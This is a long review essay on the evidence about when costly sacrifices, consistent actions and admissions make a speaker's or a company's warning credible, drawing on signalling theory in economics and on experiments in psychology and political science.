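How much listeners already trust the speaker also matters. Blom showed 1,329 American adults a headline claiming that the polar bear population at the North Pole had grown. Some read that it came from CNN and others that it came from Fox News, and they rated how much they trusted the network and how much they would have expected such a headline from it. Blom predicted that an unexpected headline would be more believable to people who distrusted the network and less believable to people who trusted it. The results supported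 this for both networks, particularly Fox. Blom measured people's expectations rather than assigning them, so other differences between the respondents could explain some of the result. Still, it makes sense that distrusted speakers, like Walster's criminal, have the most to gain from surprising people, since people may wonder what has gone wrong when a trusted source says something strange.

The listener's own wariness may matter too. *Trustworthy Tricksters* (Süssenbach, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies in which people who strongly feared being exploited changed their impression of a supposedly untrustworthy person more than others did when he turned out better than described.

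A speaker who defies even a strong expectation may not change anyone's opinion. Blom describes a 1975 experiment by McPeek and Edwards in which students heard a hippie argue against marijuana and a seminarian argue for it. Both seemed more honest and sincere than when they said what the students expected, but only the hippie changed more minds as a result.

A speaker who keeps issuing warnings will presumably stop surprising people. A retired general who calls for a smaller army is surprising the first time, but probably not after ten years. This is only an inference, because the speakers in all of these experiments took their unexpected position once. Even a predictable speaker may still lose something by speaking. A doctor who gives up a drug company's fees every year to criticise its products loses as much in the tenth year as in the first. Listeners who believe him because of that sacrifice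 should go on believing him, while listeners who react to surprise should lose interest. An experimenter could distinguish these reactions by having one speaker repeat a warning several times, making the same sacrifice each time, and measuring opinions after each warning.

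## When does a cost make a message credible?

A cost makes a message credible when people who don't believe the message wouldn't accept the cost. A doctor who gives up a drug company's fees to criticise its products is convincing if a doctor with no complaint about the products would have kept the money. The size of the fees matters only because it affects how many insincere doctors would give them up.

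Kelley and the psychologists who followed him studied how listeners explain a speaker's behavior. Economists in the 1970s and 1980s asked what a listener should conclude, given what the speaker stands to gain. The economists' answer is precise and explains why some large sacrifices are weak evidence, but real listeners follow it only loosely.

### What free messages can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs the sender nothing, whether true or false. Cheap talk can still be credible when the sender and receiver want the same outcome, as in an example from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996). The Rayco Corporation is hiring Sally for either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. She would be bored in the undemanding job if she is able and overwhelmed in the demanding one if she isn't. Rayco also wants her in the job that suits her,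 so it can believe what she says about her ability.

Farrell and Rabin then change the example so that the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance. Sally now wants that job whatever her ability, so she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

In many real cases, the sender and receiver want somewhat different actions. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this situation when the sender knows some quantity and the receiver must act on it. They showed that the sender can credibly reveal only the range in which the quantity lies, and that under certain assumptions he can convey more as the sender's and receiver's preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired the proof that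 such equilibria exist, but the theorem was correct.

For example, suppose a danger is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. A regulator wants the strictness of a rule to match the danger. A campaigner knows the danger but always wants the rule to be 10 points stricter. If the regulator believed his numbers, he would add 10 to each. If she subtracted 10 to correct for this, he would add 20, and so on.

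But the campaigner can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 30. The regulator then picks the middle of that range, 15 or 65. If the danger is exactly 30, the campaigner wants 40, which is equally far from both. He prefers 15 if the danger is lower and 65 if it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. A campaigner who wanted the rule only 2 points stricter could credibly distinguish five levels of danger, and one who wanted it 25 points stricter could convey nothing.

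The campaigner may have an unselfish reason to exaggerate. Colo and Pommey (2026) modelled an expert who wants the best for everyone and warns people about a harm they cause together, such as climate change. They found that warnings nobody can check usually fail to inform a large group. The likely reason is that each person bears only a small part of the harm they cause, so the expert wants people to cut back more than they would choose to even if they knew the truth.

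In practice, Farrell and Rabin remark, people lie less and question each other less than game theory implies they should. In Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive* (2025), people recorded true and false video messages about news events. Most of those asked to persuade viewers told the truth even when they had a financial incentive to lie, apparently because they wrongly expected viewers to find the truth more believable. So a warning that costs the speaker nothing is probably better evidence than these models suggest.

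A message can also be free to send but have consequences if people believe it. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, analysed millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower than others but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A round price is free to set, but buyers seem to read it as a sign that the seller is in a hurry. Patient sellers avoid round prices because they don't want low offers. A position against interest works in much the same way, since it can be free to state but hurt the speaker if people believe it.

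### When the wrong sender won't pay

When Sally wants the better job regardless of her ability, she needs more than words to show an employer that she is able. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) suggested that education could do this even if it taught her nothing useful. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and able workers are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs a less able person *y*, in money and effort, and an able person only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

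A less able person therefore ends up with 1 if she skips education and 2 − *y*\* if she gets it. An able person ends up with 1 or 2 − *y*\*/2. The employer judges everyone correctly if

2 − *y*\* < 1 and 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means 1 < *y*\* < 2.

If *y*\* is 1.5, for instance, a less able person would get 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, so she skips it. An able person would get 1.25 with it, so she gets the education. If *y*\* is only 0.8, both get the education and the employer learns nothing from it. If *y*\* is 2.5, neither gets it.

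The same condition applies to any signal. If sincere and insincere senders would gain equally from persuading the audience, the signal separates them when

cost to a sincere sender < gain from persuading the audience < cost to an insincere sender.

A warning can cost one company less than another because they hold different beliefs about the danger. Suppose a chemical company expects to earn $10 billion from a new product, but its scientists think there is a 30% chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion. Giving up the product would then cost it an expected $4 billion, while a company that thought the same product safe would lose the full $10 billion. If convincing the public of the danger were worth $5 billion to either company, perhaps because regulators would then restrict its competitors, only the worried company would give up the product. If it were worth $12 billion, both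 would, and the public would learn nothing from the sacrifice, even though it cost each company billions.

The difference between the two companies disappears if somebody else would pay for the accident. The worried company would then also lose $10 billion by stopping, unless its managers cared about the victims. So a sacrifice is stronger evidence when the company would be liable for the harm it warns about.

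In Spence's model, raising the required level of education, *y*\*, from 1.2 to 1.9 increases the cost of education for able people but, in his words, improves the sorting "not one bit", because the employer could already tell everyone apart. A requirement can also persist without conveying anything. If half of the applicants are less able, everyone may get up to half a unit of education because anyone without it would look less able. Similarly, an expensive safety practice that every company in an industry follows does not distinguish one company from another.

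Sometimes no suitable signal exists. If people could get only one or three units of education, the less able would still get one, and even the able would not get three. A company that has to choose between issuing a press release and closing its main business may have the same problem.

Spence also points out that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling. Likewise, a company that quietly drops a product out of fear gives outsiders evidence even if it doesn't mean to.

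### How far a halt should move a listener

Real signals rarely separate senders perfectly. Some companies that have found nothing will make a sacrifice anyway, and many that have found something won't. Bayes' rule gives the conclusion a listener should draw. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has found a grave danger in a product it is developing. Let *a* be how often a company would act in a certain way if it had found one, and *b* how often it would do so if it had not. After seeing the act, she should believe in the discovery with probability

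(0.2 × *a*) / (0.2 × *a* + 0.8 × *b*).

The figures in the table are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that companies warn of danger fairly readily, for publicity or legal protection, but seldom halt development of their own products.

| What the company does | How often if it has found a grave danger | How often if it has not | Listener's belief rises from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
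| Issues a warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Halts development | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| Halts development, when companies often have strategic reasons to do so | 30% | 15% | 33% |

A warning hardly persuades a listener. Companies that have found a danger nearly always issue one, but so do many that have found nothing. A halt persuades her much more, because a company that has found nothing would almost never halt its work. If companies that have found nothing halted five times as often, a halt would be little more persuasive than a warning, even though the company would lose just as much by halting.

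The loss affects her belief only through the ratio of *a* to *b*. If a longer halt halved the shares of sincere and insincere companies that went through with it, her belief would still be 71%. If it reduced those shares to 20% of sincere companies and 1% of insincere ones, her belief would be 83%.

By the same arithmetic, her belief should drop from 20% to about 6% if the company issues no warning, because a company that had found a danger would probably have mentioned it. If the company doesn't halt development, her belief should drop only to 15%, because most companies that had found a danger would have carried on anyway.

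### From "they believe it" to "it is true"

In Spence's model, applicants know how able they are, and in Crawford and Sobel's, the sender is better informed than the receiver. But a company can be sincere and still wrong, depending on how good its scientists are and what data they have.

Suppose that companies that conclude there is a grave danger are right half the time, and that there is a danger in 5% of the cases where a company has not concluded that. A listener who is 71% sure that the halting company believes there is a grave danger should put the chance of a real one at 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.05, or about 37%. If such companies were right 90% of the time, she should put it at about 66%. Even if the company gave up so much that she had no doubt of its sincerity, her estimate should rise only to 50% in the first case and 90% in the second. So once she is fairly sure the company means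 it, she would learn more from seeing its data than from a bigger sacrifice.

A sacrifice can even be a reason to doubt the sender's judgment. If ten companies have seen similar evidence and only one halts, it is probably the one that took the most alarming view of it. The listener should consider why the other nine carried on, though the reason may be money.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A sender can make a message credible by bearing a cost immediately or by arranging to bear one later if he breaks his word. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon compares these methods for governments that want a rival to believe they would fight. In his terms, a leader sinks costs when he does something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. He ties his hands when he makes a public commitment that his own citizens will punish him for abandoning.

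In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war because a leader who has trapped himself may have to fight. Fearon acknowledged the puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real crisis.

For companies, the two methods provide evidence of different things. A carmaker that withdraws a model gives up sales now, which suggests that it is worried now. Suppose it instead signs a contract to compensate every owner if it resumes sales before independent inspectors approve the car. The contract is good evidence that the company will wait for the inspectors, but not that it thinks the car is dangerous, because a company that expects approval next week loses almost nothing by signing.

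Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilising troops is expensive but also makes victory likelier. Bluffing is possible in his model, so a sacrifice that also strengthens the person making it is a less reliable signal than a pure loss of the same size. A carmaker that withdraws a model shortly before replacing it is making this kind of sacrifice.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs are payments the sender has committed to make in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are payments the sender makes in advance and can offset by carrying out the threat. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters wastes the money if there is no war but suffers fewer losses if there is one.

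### Do listeners respond to costs as the theory predicts?

The theory predicts how senders behave better than how receivers do. In the experiments reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) randomly gave some senders a stronger reason to carry out a threat. These senders were more likely to pay to show it, as the theory predicts. But receivers were no more likely to back down when the sender had paid. Threats that cost nothing already deterred 51% of receivers in an online version and 56% in a version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

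The cost in those games was small, 2 on a scale of 10, so Quek later tested three levels of cost in a study of 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each person saw one kind of cost at one level, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly).

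| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk (X has paid and can't recover it) | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment (X will pay over time and can't recover it) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands (X pays only if it backs down) | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible (X has paid and recovers it by carrying out the threat) | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made the threat more credible, although the gain for instalments was small enough to be due to chance. Low costs did no better than no cost, except when X could recover them. Respondents knew X could have paid up to 10, and may have thought a country that paid 2 was half-hearted. A rich company that makes a small sacrifice could seem half-hearted too.

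Reducible costs did best, but revealing a country's intentions is only part of how they work. They also give the country a new reason to attack, because attacking gets its money back.

The wording also affected the answers. Average ratings of threats that cost nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, even though a cost of zero is the same whatever its kind. That gap is larger than the effect of the highest cost in three of the four experiments, so it is safer to compare ratings within a row than between rows. These ratings all concern threats, which are credible if the sender means them. Someone judging a warning must also ask whether the sender is right.

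Other evidence broadly supports the theory. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that members of the Israeli parliament also took both sunk costs and tied hands as signs of resolve. In *Does Costly Signaling Matter?*, Potter and Gray (2008) varied how costly a real candidate's campaign materials were and found an effect on both turnout and vote choice. But voters may have been impressed by the candidate's effort without believing the candidate's message.

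People also seem to demand more proof of good intentions than of bad ones. A survey experiment in *Quick on the Draw* found that Americans saw mobilising a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. The paper attributes this to a bias towards negative information. Another possible reason, according to the theory, is that a country can send withdrawn troops back, so removing them may cost it less than it appears to.

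Courts and legislatures try to make witnesses credible by punishing lies. Lupia (2004) summarises a theory that he and Mathew McCubbins developed in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), in which listeners normally believe a speaker only if they think he knows the answer and shares their interests. But a threat of verification, a penalty for lying or a visible and costly effort can make up for qualities the speaker lacks. A penalty, for example, gives someone with opposed interests a reason to tell the truth, though it can't give him knowledge he lacks.

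Experiments in which people predicted coin flips supported the theory. Boudreau and McCubbins, in *Competition in the Courtroom*, tested it on a harder task and gave people advice from two competing experts. With competition alone, unsophisticated participants still made worse decisions than sophisticated ones. Decisions improved greatly when the experts also faced a penalty for lying or a threat of verification.

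The effect was much weaker in surveys about real politics. Lupia had found that people were more likely to accept an expert's prediction about who would run air traffic control if they heard that he had testified under oath. Nyhan reanalysed that survey of 1,067 Americans and confirmed the result, but two similar questions in the same survey, on airbags and on Medicare premiums, showed almost no effect. In the first of his own three studies, a telephone survey of 514 people, he compared testimony before Congress with a press release on four political issues. When people heard only one side, testimony had no clear overall effect on any of the issues. He also found almost no effect among 283 students, whether the questions were about facts, predictions or policies. In the last study, 102 people saw a photograph of a man either speaking at a press conference or taking an oath with his hand raised,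 and the oath made no substantial difference.

The exceptions mostly followed party lines. Testimony for a proposal by Howard Dean, a Democrat, persuaded people who were not Republicans. But when the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office testified against limits on malpractice lawsuits, Republicans became less supportive of them.

Nyhan suggests that testimony may do so little because prosecutions for perjury are rare, especially when a witness is giving an opinion about policy. That fits the theory. Suppose a lie is worth $1,000 to a witness and a conviction would cost him $500,000. If prosecutors convict one liar in 10,000, the expected penalty is only $50, so lying pays. But Nyhan didn't ask respondents about perjury, and they may not have thought about penalties at all. In the laboratory, the experimenters impose the penalty themselves, whereas a survey respondent who reads that an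 economist testified under oath has to remember that perjury is punished and guess how often.

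## Does acting on a warning persuade more than stating it?

People who follow their own advice persuade others more than people who give the same advice and openly ignore it. Acting on the advice makes speakers seem much more credible and listeners more likely to copy them, but it only slightly increases listeners' support for the policies they recommend. Sacrificing more than consistency requires doesn't seem to help, and it can irritate listeners who have chosen differently.

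Most of the experiments described so far compared one set of words with another. Walster's criminal only said that he wanted tougher courts, and even a witness under oath only makes statements. A company that stops selling a product because it thinks the product is dangerous acts on its warning, and there is separate research on how actions spread beliefs.

### Eating the mushroom

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people learn what others really believe by watching what they do. He called the acts that convince them credibility-enhancing displays. Such an act seems worthwhile to someone who holds the belief, but someone who doesn't would expect to lose by it. If a man tells you that a mushroom is edible, you may wonder whether he means it, but if he eats it, you can be fairly sure he does. This is close to Spence's condition for a useful signal, which is that insincere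 senders would lose too much by sending it.

An action can back up a claim without being a sacrifice. A man who says a mushroom is edible and then eats it gets a meal. Warnings are harder to back up with an action. A man who calls a mushroom poisonous and leaves it alone has shown very little, because someone who dislikes mushrooms would do the same. He is more convincing if he is hungry and has nothing else to eat. Similarly, a company that warns about a product and stops selling it gives good evidence of its sincerity only if the product was making money.

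### Solar panels in Connecticut

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested Henrich's idea outside the laboratory in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018). Between 2012 and 2015, towns in Connecticut ran a campaign that offered residents group prices on solar panels for a limited time. A volunteer in each town, often an official, encouraged neighbours to take part. The campaign chose these organisers for their local connections, and about two thirds never installed panels through it themselves. Across 58 towns with 1.4 million residents, organisers who installed panels through the campaign recruited 62.8% more residents than those who didn't.

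The organisers who installed solar panels may have been keener, or their towns may have had better installers. An organiser with a shaded roof can't install panels however keen he is, so Kraft-Todd and colleagues estimated the effect of installing from differences in whether organisers' roofs were suitable. In a near-final draft covering 56 towns, this method gave about 27 extra installations per town (95% confidence interval 10 to 45). Sunny towns may have good roofs for organisers and residents alike, but the simpler comparison held up after adjusting for the number of suitable homes in each town.

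That shows installing panels helped, but not why. An organiser with panels can also show neighbours his electricity bills and tell them what the builders were like. Three online experiments investigated the reason.

In one experiment, 200 people read an appeal from an organiser who had chosen either to install solar panels or not to. They then rated how likely they would be to install panels themselves, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 if he had panels and 3.97 if he didn't, a *d* of 0.75. In a parallel experiment, 399 people also read that they had accidentally overheard what the organiser privately thought of solar power. His panels then made less difference (4.00 against 3.60, a *d* of 0.25), and his private opinion mattered much more (5.20 if he believed in solar power and 2.40 if he didn't). The average was 4.89 when he had no panels but privately believed in solar power, and 2.46 when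 he had panels but privately doubted it.

So people treated the panels mainly as evidence of what the organiser believed, and relied on them less once they knew the organiser's beliefs. The same may be true of companies. Internal documents in which a company's scientists describe a danger might persuade the public as well as an expensive gesture would, and documents in which they dismiss the danger might make the gesture unconvincing.

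The last experiment covered four rarer habits: wearing a face mask when ill, replacing lawns with more sustainable plants, buying carbon offsets for flights and buying only second-hand goods. Among 1,206 people, an organiser who practised the habit was again more persuasive, but the effect size was only *d* = 0.33.

These experiments, like Walster's, lacked a neutral comparison. The organiser without panels had decided against buying what he was recommending, so the results combine a reward for acting with a penalty for hypocrisy. An organiser who rented a flat and couldn't install panels would have helped to separate the two. Installing panels also wasn't much of a sacrifice, since Kraft-Todd and colleagues note that most American buyers start to save money within a few years. The study is good evidence that actions should match words, but it provides little evidence on whether speakers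 are more persuasive when they sacrifice more.

### The climate scientist's electricity bill

Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people think about energy, recalls in *No One's Perfect* (Behavioral Scientist) that an audience member at one of her seminars asked why he should listen to her when she had flown there. She thought the question was irrelevant to her research, but she later studied whether such attacks work, with David Krantz and Elke Weber.

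In a 2016 study by Attari and her colleagues, people read about a leading climate researcher who advised an audience to use less energy, and then learned about his habits. His home energy use affected his credibility more than his flying did, although flying usually accounts for much more of a researcher's emissions. The researchers later suggested that many people excuse flying as part of the job. If so, listeners judge a speaker by the choices he is free to make, and a company would gain little credibility by withdrawing a product that a court was about to ban.

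That study measured people's own plans to save energy. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked whether a researcher's conduct also affects support for laws and public spending, which is closer to what a company's warning might change. Each of 3,646 Americans read about a researcher who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone asked about his home, he described either a modest house with a low energy bill or a large one with a high bill.

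On a scale from −1 to 1, the researcher's credibility averaged 0.51 with the low bill and 0.07 with the high one, a gap of 22% of the scale's width. Support for five of the policies was only about 0.2 points higher with the low bill on a scale from 1 to 5, or 5% of that scale's width. The sixth policy, more renewable energy, was popular with either bill, and the difference of 0.07 could be due to chance.

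The difference in credibility scores probably overstates the gain in trust, because one of the six questions used to calculate the score asked whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice. Respondents had just read whether it did.

Attari and colleagues also found that people who thought the researcher credible were much more likely to support the policy he recommended. Of the 81 people who rated him most credible when he recommended a carbon tax, 69 supported the tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who rated him least credible. But people who already like a tax probably think better of anyone who recommends it. The difference of 0.2 is more reliable evidence because the experimenters assigned the energy bills at random.

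A speaker can also regain credibility after acting inconsistently. In a second experiment, 1,772 people read about a researcher who had used a lot of energy and either had or had not since cut back. The one who had cut back was about as credible as a researcher with a small footprint in the 2016 study, even if he had cut back only partly. That is encouraging for a company that decides late to act on its own warnings. But the researcher had only wasted energy, and people may be less forgiving of a company that profited for years from something it now calls dangerous.

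### When a sacrifice irritates people

A speaker who lives up to his principles can also make listeners feel judged. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for three words about vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The students who most expected vegetarians to look down on meat-eaters chose the most negative words. In a second study of 255 students, those who first considered how vegetarians would judge them then rated vegetarians slightly less favourably.

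The same students were also slightly less enthusiastic about eating meat (4.92 versus 5.15 on a 7-point scale). The difference was marginally significant and may come from the order of the questions. The other group answered the questions about meat right after rating vegetarians and then considering how vegetarians would judge them, so defending meat was their first chance to respond to that judgment. Still, the difference suggests that people can resent someone's example without rejecting the cause.

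Resentment seems to depend on whether the listener has faced the same choice. Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen (2018), in *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?*, asked half of their participants to sign a petition supporting grocery shops that sell food without packaging, and to share it online. Most refused, and the researchers dropped those who agreed. All 214 remaining participants then read a post by Tim, a student who had signed the petition either for the environment or to save money.

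People who had refused to sign liked Tim less when he had signed for the environment (4.41 out of 7, against 5.08 when he wanted to save money). People who had never received the request liked him more (5.65 against 4.98). On average across both groups, his motive made no difference to how much people liked the idea of the shops.

*Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020) tested both hypocrisy and excessive virtue. It analysed answers from 2,204 Americans who read about Katherine Branner, described as either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour. She recommended a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10% more than the standard one. In the unsustainable version, she hadn't bought the plan, ate a lot of meat and had made no effort to fly less. In the somewhat sustainable version, she had bought it, ate less meat than before and avoided flying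 when she could. In the highly sustainable version, she had bought it, had one of the most efficient homes in the country, ate no meat or cheese and never flew.

The table shows how credible people found her, from −1 to 1, and how likely they were to look into the plan, from 1 to 5.

| Branner's lifestyle | Scientist's credibility | Interest after hearing the scientist | Neighbour's credibility | Interest after hearing the neighbour |
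|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 2.57 | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 3.08 | 0.59 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 2.97 | 0.56 | 2.95 |

Hypocrisy reduced interest by about half a point for the scientist and by less than 0.2 points for the neighbour, perhaps because people hold experts to a higher standard. Extreme virtue did not increase credibility. It seemed to reduce interest by about 0.1 points, but that could well be chance (*p* = 0.09).

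The evidence for a hypocrisy penalty is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an impressive sacrifice backfires. People do sometimes dislike virtuous people. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of research on the social costs of helping others, describes laboratory games in which some players pay to fine the most cooperative members of their group. But people who dislike a speaker may still be persuaded by him, and the loss of persuasiveness in Sparkman and Attari's experiment was tiny at most.

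Bolderdijk and colleagues' results suggest that if a company gave up a profitable product for safety reasons, competitors who had faced the same choice and carried on would resent it, as would employees who had argued against the withdrawal. Customers who knew about the danger and kept buying may also feel judged. Most other people have never had to make such a decision, so, like those who had never heard of the petition, they may admire the company for it.

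### From a person to a company

Lambert Zixin Li and Sarah Soule studied companies' statements about the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. According to the Journal of Management Studies, 1,050 Americans each rated one of 525 real statements, and 600 people took part in a follow-up experiment. They concluded, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that a chief executive's political statement can improve a company's reputation when the company's conduct matches it.

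The kind of action may matter too. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that people are more likely to buy from brands that correct or compensate for harm they have caused than from brands that do good in unrelated ways, which seems less sincere. Withdrawing a dangerous product is a clear example of a company correcting harm it caused.

Both studies measure what people think of a company or buy from it, not whether they believe its warnings, and neither isolates the cost to the company. *Corporate Intent* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled experiment. Its 1,399 American participants considered firms that took the same environmental action and earned the same cash flows, but whose chief executives cited either profit or social concern as the reason. The stated reason affected what investors would pay. Because the cash flows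 were the same, the experiment shows that people care about a company's motives, but not whether they would find a company more convincing if it lost more.

The results about individuals probably carry over best where a company has been contradicting itself. A company that calls its own product dangerous and keeps selling it resembles the scientist who recommends a plan she hasn't bought, and withdrawing the product should remove the penalty for inconsistency. The solar study is a weaker guide to what a withdrawal would achieve beyond that, because the public can't copy a company that closes a product line the way residents could copy their organiser. The public can only believe the company or support stricter rules, and the best available figure for support is Attari's 0.2 points out of 5.

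It's also harder to tell what a company believes than what one person, like the solar organiser, believes. A chemical company might withdraw a solvent because its toxicologists found a danger, because its lawyers feared a lawsuit or because sales were falling. If actions persuade mainly by revealing what someone believes, as the solar experiments suggest, listeners will discount such a withdrawal in the way Kelley described, unless the company publishes the toxicologists' report with it.

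## When do people read a sacrifice as a strategy?

People read a sacrifice as a strategy when they can see how it might benefit the person making it. Suppose a chemical company withdraws a solvent and says it is toxic, and a newspaper then reports that the patent on the solvent was about to expire and that the company has just patented a replacement. The solvent may still be toxic, and the company may sincerely think so, but the patents could explain the withdrawal even if neither were true.

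Researchers call a hidden, self-serving reason an ulterior motive. Critics allege one when they say that AI companies talk up the dangers of their products to advertise them. In theory, suspicion should only move a listener back towards what she thought before the sacrifice, not make her believe the opposite. In experiments, though, people sometimes think worse of someone who did good for a selfish reason than of someone who did no good at all.

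### Noticing the motive

People often overlook obvious motives. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, review the tendency to explain people's actions by their character or beliefs even when the situation fully accounts for them. In the classic demonstration, people who read an essay for or against Fidel Castro tended to think the writer meant it, even when they knew someone else had chosen his side.

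In experiments published between 1990 and 1996, the social psychologist Steven Fein and his colleagues found that suspicion weakens this tendency. Some readers learned that a student had freely chosen which side to argue in an essay, but that his professor favoured the same side. These readers thought harder about why he had written it and were slower to decide what he believed. But suspicious people were willing to draw strong conclusions once they learned something that made other explanations less plausible. So suspicion seems to make people suspend judgment, and a company with honest reasons can still persuade them with evidence.

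Marketing researchers have studied the same kind of reasoning in shoppers. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term "persuasion knowledge", which Isaac and Grayson define as what people learn about persuasion and use whenever they think someone is trying to persuade them. A shopper who doubts a sign saying "only two left" is using persuasion knowledge.

*Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) examined when people suspect the motives of a salesperson who flatters a customer. Flattery can help make a sale only if it comes before the purchase. Some participants played the customer, which kept their minds busy, while others only observed. When the ulterior motive was obvious, both groups used it to judge the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the customers found the salesperson more sincere than the observers did. Similarly, people who only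 glance at a headline may believe a company's sacrifice is sincere, while journalists and competitors have time to look for a motive.

Knowing about persuasion doesn't always make people more suspicious, because they also know which tactics honest sellers use. In four studies, Isaac and Grayson found that drawing on this knowledge can make a seller more credible. For example, a shopper might trust a money-back guarantee more once she realises how much it would cost someone selling bad goods. *Priming Skepticism*, a later paper, argues that researchers often missed this effect because they used sceptical material to get participants thinking about persuasion. This gives a reason to doubt that people who understand persuasion will distrust every costly gesture.

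### Good works next to profits

*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) tested how people judge a good deed when they see a selfish motive behind it. In the first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteered several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Those who read only one version rated him less moral when she worked at a homeless shelter (4.75 out of 9) than when she worked at a coffee shop (5.62). Those who read both versions rated him about the same in each and thought he did more good at the shelter.

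In another experiment, 145 people read about a shop owner who spent millions to attract customers. They rated him 5.70 if he gave the money to charity and 6.34 if he bought advertising, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the test with 501 Americans and found a much larger gap, 5.28 against 6.76 (*d* = 0.84). Their participants also found the donor more deceptive than the advertiser.

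Newman and Cain think that people compare a donor with a selfless donor, but don't compare an advertiser with a philanthropist. The donor's rating rose to 6.53 when they reminded readers that the donor could have bought advertising instead, and the advertiser's rating fell to 5.49 when they reminded other readers that the advertiser could have given to charity. Alcala and colleagues found the same reversal.

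Both scenarios stated the selfish motive as a fact, but in real life people usually have to guess. An experiment about the clothing chain Gap came closer to real life. In 2006 Gap pledged half of its profits from certain products to fighting disease. Newman and Cain gave 206 people a description of Gap, with or without the campaign, and told some of them that Gap kept the other half.

| What people read about Gap | Liking (1 to 9) | Morality (1 to 9) |
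|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the campaign | 5.74 | 5.86 |
| Gap gives half of the profits away | 5.91 | 7.12 |
| Gap gives half away and keeps half | 5.16 | 5.93 |
| The same, plus a reminder that Gap didn't have to give anything | 5.83 | 6.91 |

Mentioning the profit eliminated the moral credit for the donation. It also seemed to make people like Gap less than if they had never heard of the campaign, but that difference of 0.58 is small enough to be chance. So for a real company, the evidence that a visible gain cancels the credit for a good deed is stronger than the evidence that it makes people think less of the company than if it had done nothing.

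*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) proposes that the penalty arises because people reserve praise and trust for good deeds that involve sacrifice, so someone who seeks praise or trust without sacrificing anything looks like a cheat. In one of the paper's experiments, 601 people read about a resort owner who cared only about money and earned the same amount in every version of the story. People rated his morality 7.15 out of 9 when he renovated his kitchen and pool, 6.98 when he cleaned up a nearby beach and told hardly anyone, and 6.53 when he cleaned up the beach and advertised it.

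Disclosing the gain also helped. Another 1,195 people read about the owner of a drug company who was asking investors for loans. She planned to make $7 million from a drug and to give the drug free to poor people in developing countries. They rated her 6.32 when she told investors about the free drugs but not the profit, 7.99 when she told them about both, and 7.45 when she had no charitable plan. A company that gives up a product for safety reasons and also benefits from doing so would probably do better to disclose the benefit than to let a reporter find it. But these experiments measured opinions of the person or company, not whether people believed a factual claim.

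### Small admissions as a tactic

Admitting a weakness can be a sales technique. In the 1960s Avis advertised that it was only number two in car hire and therefore tried harder. Researchers call a message two-sided if it includes points against its own case.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis combined 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with about 20,000 participants. Two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive when they answered the objections they raised (a correlation of about 0.08, or a *d* of roughly 0.15) and slightly less persuasive when they didn't (about −0.05, or a *d* of roughly −0.1). In advertisements, however, unanswered admissions increased credibility without reducing persuasiveness. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising also found that admissions make the advertiser more credible and improve attitudes to the brand. Admitting a fault therefore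 helps a little, and most reliably when the speaker also answers the objection it raises.

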